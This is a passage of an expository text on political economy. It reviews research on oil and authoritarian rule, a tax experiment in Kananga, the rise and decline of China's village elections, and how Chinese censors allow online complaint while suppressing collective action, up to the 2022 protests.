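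The timing is good evidence for the rentier argument, because oil seems to have begun protecting rulers only once they controlled the money. But Andersen and Ross had no reliable country-by-country data on nationalisation, so they could not test this directly. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the date they choose for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. They think even the larger estimate is too low, because their analysis includes democracies, which oil does not seem to harm on average.

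### Where the dispute stands

The harmful effect may be confined to one region. Smith and Waldner find that since the early 1980s oil producers have mostly become democratic in Latin America and stayed autocratic in the Middle East, with mixed results in Africa and Southeast Asia. Mexico and Indonesia, both large producers with long-standing authoritarian governments, democratised around the end of the twentieth century. Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

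Smith and Waldner think the global pattern comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small ones on its eastern shore distort the comparison. Oil may have helped these small monarchies survive as separate countries. Similar places without oil could have been absorbed into larger states, and so would not appear in the data. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence that oil harms democracy in general.

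Oil discoveries are a somewhat better test than oil production because they depend more on luck. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries between 1950 and 2010. Finding a giant oil or gas field made a leader less likely to lose office, but only where democracy was weak. Giant mineral discoveries had the same effect whether democracy was weak or strong.

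In 2001, Ross thought oil and other minerals both made countries less democratic. But in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence only for petroleum, which he says makes authoritarian governments last longer.

Researchers still disagree. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from a consensus than it was a decade earlier. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) reports that recent studies designed to separate cause from coincidence have challenged the view that resources are a curse, but many of these studies concern local economic benefits, not whether rulers keep power. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus that oil harms democracy, but find substantial evidence that a lot of oil stabilises authoritarian rule. This narrower claim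 has held up best against criticism, though the Latin American cases are evidence against it too.

### A tax campaign in Kananga

An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested whether taxes themselves make people demand a say in government, which comparisons between countries cannot easily show. In 2015, the country divided its provinces into smaller ones, and the provincial government in Kananga, a city of about a million people, lost a territory rich in diamonds. The provincial finance minister said revenue fell by 40 percent. The provincial government turned to a property tax that it had never seriously tried to collect from ordinary households.

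Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied the campaign that followed. The government chose 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods at random and in 2016 sent collectors door to door there. They registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly what a typical household earned in a day. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax office, but almost nobody did. Some households in both groups received leaflets about the campaign, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the collectors' visits rather than of hearing about the tax.

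The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. In early 2017, the government held public meetings about taxes and spending, and invited people to put anonymous evaluations of its work in a box in the city centre. Weigel used attendance at the meetings and submission of evaluations to measure participation, leaving out one part of the city because of violence. People in taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to take part, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost them about a day's household income in fares and lost time. An average of eight months had passed since the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

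Being registered for the tax made people more likely to participate, but paying it did not. Weigel thinks many were bargaining before they decided whether to pay. One person at a meeting said, "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing", and asked why people should pay. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to see the provincial government as more capable, which may have made speaking up seem more worthwhile.

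This is strong evidence that asking people for taxes can make them ask for something in return, but it does not show that they get it. The government was autocratic, had invited people to speak, and could ignore what they said. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, notes that three quarters of those who came to the meetings were men. It also asks whether people would respond as strongly to indirect taxes, which are less visible because they are included in the price of goods.

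### Why a ruler without oil might allow a freer press

A ruler who depends on taxes needs officials who keep roads open, courts working and businesses running. He can't see for himself which officials do their jobs, and they won't report their own failures. He can send inspectors or secret police, but officials may bribe them. Independent newspapers are harder to buy off, because there are many of them and their reporters want stories. But people also learn from newspapers how badly they are governed and how many others are angry, which makes it easier for them to act together against the ruler.

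*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models a ruler's choice between a free press and censorship. To illustrate the main idea with invented numbers, suppose the ruler gets 10 units from the economy if a free press keeps officials working, and only 6 if he censors it. A free press gives him a 20 percent chance of losing power and all the income that comes with it, while censorship cuts this to 5 percent. His oil income is the same either way, as long as he stays in power.

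| Oil income | Expected income with a free press | Expected income with censorship | Better choice for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 × 10 = 8.0 | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 | Free press |
| 10 | 0.80 × 20 = 16.0 | 0.95 × 16 = 15.2 | Free press |
| 20 | 0.80 × 30 = 24.0 | 0.95 × 26 = 24.7 | Censorship |
| 30 | 0.80 × 40 = 32.0 | 0.95 × 36 = 34.2 | Censorship |

The newspapers are as useful for checking officials in the last row as in the first, but honest officials now add only a small part of the ruler's income, and he has much more to lose if he loses power. His choice changes when oil income reaches about 15. He still has an information problem, but he can leave it unsolved. The oil is easy to monitor because most of it leaves through a few pipelines and ports.

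Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested the idea with data on many countries over several years. The media were less free in countries with more oil, and the link was strongest in undemocratic countries. Unlike Ross's original result, the link remained after they adjusted for lasting differences between countries. They also adjusted for income, the level of democracy, and the size of the country and its government.

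The result does not prove that rulers value newspapers as a check on officials. An oil-rich ruler might censor because he has more to lose, or because he can afford to buy the newspapers. Either would produce the same pattern even if no ruler ever learned anything useful from a journalist.

### Norway, Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913. When companies found large amounts of oil in its waters in 1969, voters, parties and courts were already established and could argue over the money. The government saved much of it in a public fund and kept taxing people heavily. England's Parliament was similarly established before the tax bureaucracy.

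Norway was also less dependent on oil than the Gulf states. In 1995, fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of its economy, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait, so its government still needed productive workers. Botswana, which van der Ploeg (2011) groups with Norway as a resource-rich success, is in some ways a better example. It was very poor when it held its first elections in the 1960s, shortly before diamonds were discovered there, and it remained a democracy even as minerals came to dominate its exports.

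Holding elections before oil production begins is not always enough to secure democracy. Guyana already had an elected government when it recently became an oil producer. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll see serious threats to the country's democracy, but they attribute them to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and politicians' weak commitment to democracy rather than to oil.

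Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in a 1979 coup, and nobody could hold him to account when large-scale oil production began in the 1990s. Average income rose to one of the highest levels in Africa, but most people stayed poor. The rentier argument predicts that a ruler will buy support, but not from how many people. A ruler who already controls the army may need to pay only his relatives, guards and a few officials.

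Kuwait's rulers share far more oil revenue with their citizens, who get free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and usually a government job, and pay no income tax. The country also has a tradition of bargaining that began when its rulers needed money from merchants. The 1962 constitution created an elected assembly that could question ministers and often did. But the emir has suspended the assembly several times, most recently in 2024, and citizens could not stop him by withholding taxes because they paid almost no tax.

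Even new taxes don't necessarily bring representation. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018, when oil income was low, and tripled it to 15 percent in 2020, but the country still has no elected national legislature. The tax was indirect, and ICTD suspects that indirect taxes may provoke less reaction. The government could also still pay for benefits and police.

The Gulf states do need workers, but most of them are foreigners. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population. They build the roads and staff the hospitals, but they cannot vote and receive few of the benefits citizens get. An employer or the government can send them home if they strike.

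## The rise and decline of China's village elections

In the 1980s, China's government was poor and could not supervise the officials who ran its villages. About 700,000 village governments governed nearly a billion people. They built roads, schools and irrigation ditches, and enforced the one-child policy. Many villagers suspected their leaders of leasing village land to businesses and pocketing the rent, and higher officials could not tell which leases were legitimate.

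Each village had a committee led by a chairman and a Communist Party branch led by a secretary. The party at first appointed both leaders, then let villagers elect the chairman. In the 2000s, when it had far more money and staff, the party began to take away the chairman's power. Few other autocracies have given people a vote and then made that vote matter less in a period with such good records.

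### From a few villages to a national law

The first elected committees appeared in late 1980 and early 1981 in Guangxi, in southern China, without the knowledge of local authorities. O'Brien and Li (2000), in *Accommodating “Democracy” in a One-Party State*, describe them as a stopgap, formed when families had gone back to farming for themselves, the old collective teams had stopped working, and nobody was keeping order. The committees banned gambling, repaired bridges and settled disputes. If two farmers rejected a ruling, the committee might ask every adult in the village to decide by secret ballot. Both farmers paid a deposit beforehand, and the loser's money went partly to the winner and partly to the voters for their time.

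Peng Zhen, a senior party leader, liked the idea and had elected committees written into the 1982 constitution. For several years, though, higher officials appointed most committee members. When the national legislature debated a law on village elections in 1987, opponents warned that villagers would vote out any chairman who did what the township, the level of government just above the village, wanted. They feared that tax collection, grain deliveries and birth control would suffer.

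Peng replied that the party could not supervise village officials itself, "not even if we had 48 hours a day". He also warned that villagers would "sooner or later attack our rural cadres with their shoulder poles". So he thought the party needed villagers to help supervise officials, and he feared what villagers might do without a vote.

The legislature passed a trial law that November. After the government crushed the protests of 1989, opponents tried to get the law repealed, but the ministry in charge of elections argued that holding them would prevent "an even larger crisis". In August 1990, a member of the party's top leadership told officials to carry out the law instead of debating it.

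Many township officials kept delaying or rigging elections, but some villagers learned the law and used it against them. In Liaoning, after a township barred several candidates and refused a secret ballot, more than a dozen villagers paid their own way to petition county officials, then provincial ones, then the central government. They recited the law from memory at each stop and asked for a new election.

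By the late 1990s, most villages had voted at least once, but many had little real choice. In late 1998, the responsible minister reported that 60 percent of villages had held elections with more candidates than posts. O'Brien and Li surveyed 478 villages in seven provinces in 1997 and estimated that only 17 percent had let villagers or their representatives choose the candidates. Three southern provinces held their first elections in 1999 and Tibet in 2002, according to O'Brien and Han (2009), in *Path to Democracy?*

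### Why an autocrat might want elected officials

*The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for village elections that does not assume the government wanted democracy. A central government wants village officials to do some things that villagers like, such as building roads, and others that they hate, such as enforcing birth limits. Unsupervised officials will neglect both and enrich themselves. The government can expand its bureaucracy until its own staff can catch them, but this takes money and years. It can instead let villagers, who already know what their officials are doing, vote them out. This is cheap, but an official who wants to win the next election has little reason to enforce orders that voters hate.

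A hypothetical example shows how the government's choice between elected and appointed officials depends on supervision. Suppose the government gains 10 units if all the popular tasks are done, and another 10 if all the unpopular ones are. An appointed official does only as much of each as the county can check. An elected official does 80 percent of the popular tasks, because voters are watching, but only half as much of the unpopular ones as an appointed official would.

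| Share of work the county can check | Value of an appointed official | Value of an elected official | Better for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Election |
| 50% | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 | Election, narrowly |
| 80% | 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Appointment |

The government should switch to appointment once the county can check about 53 percent of the work. In the earlier summary condition, better supervision raises S, the value of substitutes, and resistance to unpopular orders is part of R, what the ruler expects to lose to an empowered public.

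The party kept R small in other ways. It allowed real elections only in villages, the lowest level of administration, so villagers could dismiss the village chairman who leased out their land but nobody above him. Candidates had no parties or common platforms, and a chairman was not a state official and could not expect promotion into the bureaucracy.

### What changed after the first election

To test the theory, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues collected records from 217 villages covering 1986 to 2005. The Ministry of Agriculture had picked these villages in 1986 to represent rural China, and its staff visited them every month. The researchers could therefore use written accounts instead of asking people what they remembered.

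Provinces introduced elections at different times, and villages had no say in the date. Within a province, the date of a village's first election was unrelated to its income, size, earlier spending or any other characteristic the researchers checked. The researchers could therefore compare changes in a village after its first election with changes over the same years in villages that first voted earlier or later.

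| | Average per village per year | Change after the first election |
|---|---|---|
| Public works paid for by villagers | 94,600 yuan | Up 166,040 yuan |
| Village land leased to businesses | 7.4 hectares | Down 4.1 hectares |
| Exemptions from the one-child policy | 0.55 | Up 0.10 |
| Chance of higher governments taking village land | 2% | Down 1.3 percentage points |

The rise in public works exceeds the average because villages had spent almost nothing before elections and then spent in bursts. The size of the rise is also very uncertain and could be anywhere from almost zero to about 330,000 yuan. The two results on land are at the edge of statistical significance, and the one on leasing covers only 103 villages. But all four results were in the direction the theory predicts, which would happen less than one time in a thousand if elections had no effect.

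The researchers found no change after elections in aid to poor old people without children or in public works funded by higher governments. Villagers liked both kinds of spending, but higher governments controlled them, so this is evidence against the possibility that higher governments simply treated villages better once they had voted.

Voters also seem to have rewarded chairmen whose decisions they liked. A chairman who had granted one more exemption a year from the one-child policy was about 22 percentage points more likely to stay in office. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain if elections were just for show. In AEA's *Local elections in China* (2022), Nancy Qian, one of the researchers, recalls villagers pointing at their chairman and saying they could kick him out if he did a bad job.

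### The party secretary stayed

Villagers elected the chairman but never the party secretary, so the researchers checked whether the chairman had real power. They looked at who signed four kinds of decision: repaying officials' expenses, spending on public works, reallocating land and appointing managers of village businesses. After the first election, the number of these that the chairman signed alone rose by 0.24, or 22 percent of the average, and the number that the secretary signed alone fell by 0.19. Over the whole period, however, the secretary signed about two thirds of them, alone or with the chairman.

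O'Brien and Han argue that China improved how village leaders gained power much more than how they used it. In Fujian province, no village used a secret ballot in 1989, but 95 percent did by 1997. Yet party secretaries chaired 79 percent of the committees that ran Shaanxi's elections in 2002, and townships continued to give orders to elected chairmen. In seven of 29 villages studied in Hubei, the chairman resigned within a year of being elected in 1999, frustrated by having to collect taxes and fees from neighbours. Officials in one Henan county ordered every village to start a business within a year, and villages built more than a hundred paper mills, all of which went bankrupt.

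As the last example shows, voters under this arrangement could make a chairman honest, but a county did not have to listen when they told it that its plan was foolish.

### How counties took control back

A tax reform in 2003 made it illegal for village governments to charge villagers special fees for public works. The stated aim was to reduce the burden on farmers, and higher governments promised to pay instead. Villagers had paid for about 70 percent of spending on public works in the surveyed villages, so a chairman now had to ask higher officials for money he used to raise from his voters.

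Many county governments then went further. Some required villages to get permission before spending the money in their accounts. Some posted university graduates to villages for three years, promising them party membership or a government job afterwards. Others sent county officials to spend a day or two a week in a village. The graduates and officials were there to help, but they answered to the county and could tell it what was happening there.

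By then the government could afford such supervision. Its revenue grew more than twentyfold in real terms between 1980 and 2015, and spending on the bureaucracy rose from 1.46 to 2.73 percent of the economy. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues put central government staff at about one million in the mid-1980s and 7,167,000 in 2015. The earlier figure is an approximation from an official, and the government first published a count in 2015, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same people.

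In 2019, the researchers returned to the villages for more records, and could match 101 villages with county data for 2002 to 2017. They measured a county's capacity by its government's own revenue as a share of the local economy. On average, this share rose from 3.9 percent to 5.45 percent. If capacity was why the government took back control, chairmen should have lost more power where this share grew faster, and less in remote villages that were harder to supervise.

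Both predictions held. In a village near the county seat, when the county's revenue share rose by 2.9 percentage points, the number of decisions, out of four, that the chairman signed alone fell by about half a decision. In a village 2.7 times as far from the seat, the fall was about a third smaller. The party secretary mostly began to sign these decisions together with the chairman rather than taking them over.

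Indonesia followed a similar path. Village elections were important in parts of the country, such as Java, early in President Suharto's rule. From 1979, after an oil boom greatly increased the state's capacity, his government kept the elections but reduced villages' ability to raise money and gave them grants it controlled. Oil revenue can therefore free a ruler from relying on voters by paying for officials as well as by replacing taxes.

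### Weaker evidence for the decline

The evidence that elections changed what officials did is better than the evidence for why the government later undermined elections. Villages first voted on dates that were close to random, but counties that collect more revenue may differ from other counties in many other ways. A 2017 version of the study had only descriptive evidence for why the government undermined elections. The later survey improved on that evidence but did not rule out the other differences between counties.

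The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Their results hardly changed when they adjusted for the county's size, income, roads and urbanisation, the village's economic importance, and signs of local unrest. They also considered whether ambitious county leaders were paying more attention to nearby villages. Older county party secretaries, who had less chance of promotion, did leave chairmen more freedom, but the link with revenue remained.

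The direct evidence on supervision is less consistent than the evidence on signatures. Counties with growing revenue were more likely to control village accounts, especially in nearby villages. The result for visiting officials is weaker, and the result for graduates could easily be due to chance. Rising revenue also leaves much unexplained. The average county's revenue share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, which would account for a loss of about 0.3 decisions in a nearby village and less in a distant one.

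National leadership is the most obvious other cause. The tax reform followed Hu Jintao's rise to power in 2002, and *The End of Village Democracy in China* (Hillman 2023) links the later dismantling of village elections to Xi Jinping, who has made strengthening the party his top domestic priority since 2012. Because a new leader affects all counties at once, leadership alone cannot explain why chairmen lost more power in some counties than in others, and comparing counties cannot show how much of the national decline was due to leadership. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues accept that leaders' priorities may have driven the timing, but they think the state's greater capacity made the change possible, since Beijing could hardly have imposed it with the bureaucracy it had in the 1980s.

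Elections may also have become less useful to the government. *Elite Capture and Corruption*, which draws on interviews with 57 people, describes village officials, clan elders and rich businesspeople working with township officials to manipulate elections and profit from land deals. Where this happened, voters no longer kept village officials in check, so a ruler had reason to stop relying on them even if his own staff were no better than before. V, the public's value to the ruler in the summary condition, would have fallen.

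### Money and staff before computers

Modern information technology seems to have contributed little to counties' early supervision of villages. Counties relied on permission slips, account books and people sent to live or work in the village, much as officials with written records had replaced councils in some early states. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues mention new information technology only in a footnote, where they say it has probably made supervision cheaper. Their measure of capacity also measures money, so it cannot separate what a county could find out from what it could pay for.

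The government began to take control of villages without digital tools, which came later. Under grid management, local governments divide communities into small units, each with a full-time manager who reports through a digital platform. According to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025), a district of Beijing tried this in 2004, and the rest of the country adopted it around 2014, a decade after villages began to lose their autonomy. Digital accounts have also given township governments an up-to-date view of village finances. Such tools may help the government keep control with fewer staff.

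### Village self-government by 2026

Since 2018, the party has gone beyond supervising elected chairmen and has tried to replace them with its own secretaries. Its policy, known as "carried on one shoulder", calls for one person to hold both posts. Villagers still vote, but township officials may make sure that the secretary has no serious rival.

The legislature wrote much of this into law in October 2025, in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. Changhao (2025), in *October 2025*, an issue of a newsletter on China's legislature, describes the main changes:

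- The village party organisation can nominate candidates, though groups of voters still can too.
- Candidates must support the party's leadership, and people whom the party has expelled cannot stand.
- The party secretary may also serve as chairman. The law does not require this, but party documents call for it everywhere.
- The party organisation must discuss any important matter before villagers or their representatives vote on it.

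A 2018 amendment had already lengthened chairmen's terms from three years to five to match those of local party organisations, so villagers also vote less often.

This latest stage fits the theory less well than the changes after 2003. Counties had tightened control where they could afford to and left remote villages more freedom, but the party now wants the same arrangement in rich and poor counties. The one-child policy, which elected chairmen had helped villagers avoid, ended in 2016. That should have made elections less of a problem for the government, yet the party reduced villagers' choice further. Its leaders seem to want control of villages for more than carrying out unpopular orders.

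China had about 489,000 villagers' committees in 2025, and they are still legally self-governing. Local governments may only guide and help them, and must pay for any work they delegate. But villagers with a dishonest chairman can no longer count on replacing him at the next election. They have to persuade someone above him to act, for instance by complaining online.

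## China's internet, where complaint is allowed and protest is blocked

A villager who complains online about a dishonest chairman is using a technology that many Western politicians expected to end the Communist Party's control of information. The US secretary of state George Shultz made this argument in a 1986 speech in Paris, *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He said that new technology would come from people with free access to information, but most closed societies kept even photocopiers locked up, so their leaders could either open up or fall further behind the West. He called China "a fascinating test of whether a once-closed society can be opened".

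Some experts doubted this at the time. When Shultz told a Harvard audience the same year that monitoring citizens held back Soviet technology, every member of a panel on information technology called the claim inaccurate, according to Cohen's *More Intelligence Needed*. But the idea lasted, and in 2000 President Bill Clinton compared controlling the internet in China to nailing jelly to a wall.

The prediction held up better in the Soviet Union, where Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship partly to revive a failing economy. China's government got the technology without allowing that openness. By 2013, 618 million people in China were online (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017, *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*). The government had blocked Facebook and Twitter after riots in Urumqi in 2009, and Chinese companies, which it could punish, provided alternatives. In January 2025, the Chinese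 company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a high-performing AI model whose answers also stayed close to the government's political positions (Waight, 2026).

China's government found it could let engineers and businesses exchange information without letting citizens organise, if it employed enough staff to read what people wrote. Shultz had assumed that no government could do this.

### Online complaints in place of a free press

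China's leaders depend on an economy that bad local officials can damage, so they want to know who those officials are. Local newspapers and internal reports are poor sources, because local politicians control both. But the central government regulates the big social media platforms, so a complaint about a county leader can reach Beijing without passing through that leader's office.

The government can also read a complaint and then decide how many other people see it. Online speech could therefore inform the government in place of a free press, which would also show people how many others are angry.

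A scandal in 2007 persuaded officials to take online opinion seriously. Parents searching for missing children in Shanxi province discovered more than 400 people working as slaves in brick kilns, and the news spread online faster than censors could contain it. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes the industry that followed, in which state media, universities and private companies sold "public opinion monitoring" to anyone worried about what people were posting. In 2013, 57 percent of the industry's clients were local governments, so officials were paying to monitor complaints about themselves.

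### What the censors deleted

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied what censors deleted by downloading posts from 1,382 Chinese websites soon after people wrote them, then checking repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The 11.4 million posts they collected covered topics ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a video game. Censors deleted about 13 percent of posts, mostly within a day.

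King and colleagues identified 87 bursts of online discussion and the event that set off each one. When the event was a protest, or involved people who had organised protests before, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. When it was a government policy or ordinary news, the share was slightly lower than usual. Even scathing criticism of the country's leaders did not make censors more likely to delete a post.

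Censors removed posts about these events whether or not they urged anyone to gather, and even when they supported the government. They deleted local praise for Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner, apparently because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government backed him. They also deleted a false rumour that the iodine in salt would protect people from Japan's 2011 nuclear accident. The rumour had nothing to do with politics, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt.

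This method could not detect posts that websites blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the researchers therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly assigning topics to accounts. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made almost no difference. The researchers also set up their own social media site so that they could ask the company that supplied its software how to censor it. The company's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

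Complaint was also restricted, though less than protest. Two thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review, usually because of keywords. They held 40 percent of all the posts in the experiment, and 63 percent of those never appeared, so review blocked about a quarter of the total. The filters were so crude that they caught slightly more posts that praised the government than posts that criticised it. The researchers also could not count the posts that people never wrote because they feared arrest.

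*Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018) contrasts this explanation with the view that censors remove whatever threatens the regime's legitimacy. King and colleagues' first study does not entirely rule out that view. Censors deleted 24 percent of posts on topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive, compared with 16 or 17 percent on the others, though discussion of protests may account for the difference.

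### What the remaining posts revealed

Qin and colleagues studied 13.2 billion posts published between 2009 and 2013 on Sina Weibo, then China's leading microblog. About 2.5 million contained words connected with protest. The researchers read a sample of these and found that about a third were actually about protests, which suggests a total of some 800,000 posts on a subject that Chinese newspapers mostly avoided.

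People often wrote about events before they happened. The researchers counted posts from the area where each event took place:

| Type of event | Posts on an ordinary day | Posts the day before | Posts on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 2.5 | 48.1 | 167.3 |
| Protests | 4.4 | 54.3 | 62.6 |
| Anti-Japan demonstrations | 4.5 | 924.6 | 2,036.6 |
| Coal mine accidents | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The accidents are a check on the method, since nobody can post about those in advance.

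An alarm that went off whenever anyone in a city posted a strike-related word would have detected 115 of 130 strikes a day in advance. It would also have gone off about 900 times for every strike it detected. The posts are short, though, and Qin and colleagues estimate that checking three years of alarms from the whole country would take 2,080 hours, about one person's working year.

A day's warning can be enough for a local government to limit a protest. In May 2013, people in Chengdu and Kunming planned protests against chemical plants for the same Saturday. Chengdu's local government saw posts about the plan, declared the weekend working days and ordered students to attend school. A few hundred people protested in Chengdu, compared with more than 10,000 in Kunming.

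Posts were less reliable for finding corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who were later charged with corruption with 480 in similar jobs who were not. Two to seven months before the charge, those in the first group appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that mentioned corruption, compared with 0.4 for the second. But if the government had investigated everyone who had appeared in at least one such post by two months before it acted, it would have investigated only 67 of the officials who were later charged (34 percent), along with 125 of those who were not (26 percent). A single accusation therefore meant little, though many accusations against the same official meant more.

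The government may also have stopped protecting officials from criticism once they had lost political support, which would make the posts seem more predictive than they were. Qin and colleagues checked for this in the case of Bo Xilai, a powerful politician who fell from power in 2012, and found no sign that censors had spared posts attacking him.

### How much bad news a government can allow

*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) models how a government might use journalists to watch local officials without letting people discover how many others are angry. The government permits critical reports about local matters until they reach a certain number, then stops them. People who see that many reports know things are at least that bad, but cannot tell how much worse they are.

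Suppose a country has 100 towns, and officials may have mistreated 10, 20 or 40 of them. People will revolt only if they are at least 70 percent sure that the number is 40. The chances depend on the times:

| Mistreated towns | Chance in a calm period | Chance in a tense period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 30% | 15% |
| 40 | 10% | 40% |

If the government allows no more than 20 reports, readers who see 20 know that the true number is either 20 or 40. In a calm period, the chance that it is 40 is 25 percent (10 out of 40), so nobody revolts. The government can then punish every bad official unless things are at their worst. In a tense period, the same 20 reports mean a 73 percent chance that the number is 40 (40 out of 55), so people revolt. To prevent this, the government has to lower the limit to 10. Readers will then always see 10 reports and learn nothing from them, so the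 chance of 40 stays at 40 percent. But the government will also miss many more bad officials.

The model explains why the limits on Chinese journalists keep changing. It also suggests that the internet could make a government stricter with the press. If people already learn some bad news from sources the government can't control, the government can tolerate less of it in newspapers.

Social media also changes the trade-off because officials can read a complaint before they delete it, whereas in Lorentzen's model the government never sees a report that censors stop. Good monitoring makes some speech safe to allow, since a government that will probably hear about a strike a day ahead can risk leaving up angry posts about wages. In the earlier summary condition, monitoring lowers R, what a ruler expects to lose to an informed public, as long as the public has trouble acting on what it knows.

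### Protests that spread anyway

Later work by the same researchers suggests that this speech was less safe than it looked. For *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) collected reports of 1,172 protests between 2006 and 2013, along with data on strikes. They measured how strongly each pair of cities was connected on Weibo by counting how often users in one reposted users in the other. They then subtracted the influence that cities already had on each other before Weibo began in 2009.

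A protest in one city made a protest elsewhere within two days 34 percent more likely than usual. For strikes, the increase was 21 percent. Anger over one cause, such as corruption, also spread to others, such as pollution. Just before Weibo launched, the largest wave of protests in a single week reached cities with about 4 percent of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that this share would have risen to 6 percent by 2013 without Weibo, and to nearly 15 percent with it.

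Hardly any of the posts told people where or when to meet, because censors had removed the ones that did. People seem to have protested because they read about other protests and saw the anger of those writing about them. The researchers' data on protests came from Radio Free Asia, which may have heard about more protests because of Weibo, but they think their results hold despite this.

A government therefore can't delete only the dangerous posts, because ordinary complaints can also spread protest. China's leaders responded by tightening controls after 2013, even though this meant losing some of the information that complaints provide. The South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese censors' looser social media grip 'may help flag threats'* that the authorities had detained some of Weibo's most popular commentators. Most of the best evidence that China tolerates complaint comes from before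 controls tightened.

### A warning about a new virus in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that his hospital had seven patients with an illness like SARS, which had killed hundreds of people in China in 2003. Screenshots spread online. Four days later, police made him sign a statement that he had spread false information and disturbed public order. Wuhan then reported no new cases for much of the first half of January, while local and provincial politicians held their annual meetings. The government confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people and closed off the city on 23 January. Li died of the disease two weeks later.

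Li's message was the kind of information a central government should want. But to the police it looked like the salt rumour, an unofficial claim that might cause panic. Qin and colleagues had noted that local politicians could use their own internet police to suppress bad news about their areas, even when Beijing tolerated such news. After SARS, the government had built an electronic system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to the capital. It worked badly in Wuhan because hospitals deferred to local health officials.

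But national health officials knew of the outbreak by the end of December, and on 14 January they privately told the provinces to prepare for a serious epidemic, six days before the public was warned. Monitoring can make a government aware of a danger without giving it a reason to warn people. Similarly, Bengal's governor knew about the famine of 1943 but did not declare one.

When Li died, so many people posted messages mourning him and demanding free speech that censors could not remove them all at first. The central government treated the affair as a local mistake. It sent investigators, who criticised the police, and Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to Li's family.

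### The protests of November 2022

For nearly three years, the government tried to stop Covid completely with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. By 2022 this was making many people miserable, and they said so online, but censors often deleted their posts. Lorentzen's argument applies to complaints about local officials, whom the government can punish. Lockdowns, however, were a national policy closely tied to the country's leader, Xi Jinping. When people object to a policy of the top leadership, nobody above it can use the information.

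On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had kept residents in and firefighters out, which officials denied. Within three days, people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. In Shanghai, some called for Xi to resign. The protests spread much as Qin and colleagues' work would predict, through shared anger at a distant event, with little central organisation.

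Police filled the streets, checked people's phones and later detained some participants, and the protests soon ended. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its restrictions.

How much the protests contributed is uncertain. The government had already eased some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading faster than lockdowns could stop it, and local governments were running out of money for tests. The protests probably affected the timing more than the decision. Still, they gave the leadership information that three years of monitored complaints had not persuaded it to act on. Joining a protest is risky, so it is more convincing evidence of strong feeling than a post is. The government also made the change with little preparation, when many old people had not had enough vaccine doses. Outside estimates of deaths that winter range from about one million to two million.

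### Complaint lines, pessimists and language models

The government has since tried to collect complaints in ways that keep people apart. Chinese cities run a 12345 complaints hotline, and since 2019 Beijing has ranked its neighbourhood and township governments by how quickly they respond, whether they solve the problem and whether the caller is satisfied. Somebody who calls about unpaid wages doesn't find out how many others have made the same call. Officials can learn much of what a newspaper might have reported, while the public learns very little. But officials whose careers depend on satisfied callers have a reason to press people for good ratings, so the hotline doesn't entirely solve the ruler's problem of getting accurate information.

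The limits on public speech have become stricter than a fear of protest would seem to require. In September 2025, the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that stirred up hostility or spread pessimism, including the claim that hard work is useless, even though people who post such things are not organising anyone. The campaign looks more like an attempt to protect the regime's reputation than like the censorship King and colleagues found in 2011 and 2013, though the government may also think a gloomy public is more likely to protest.

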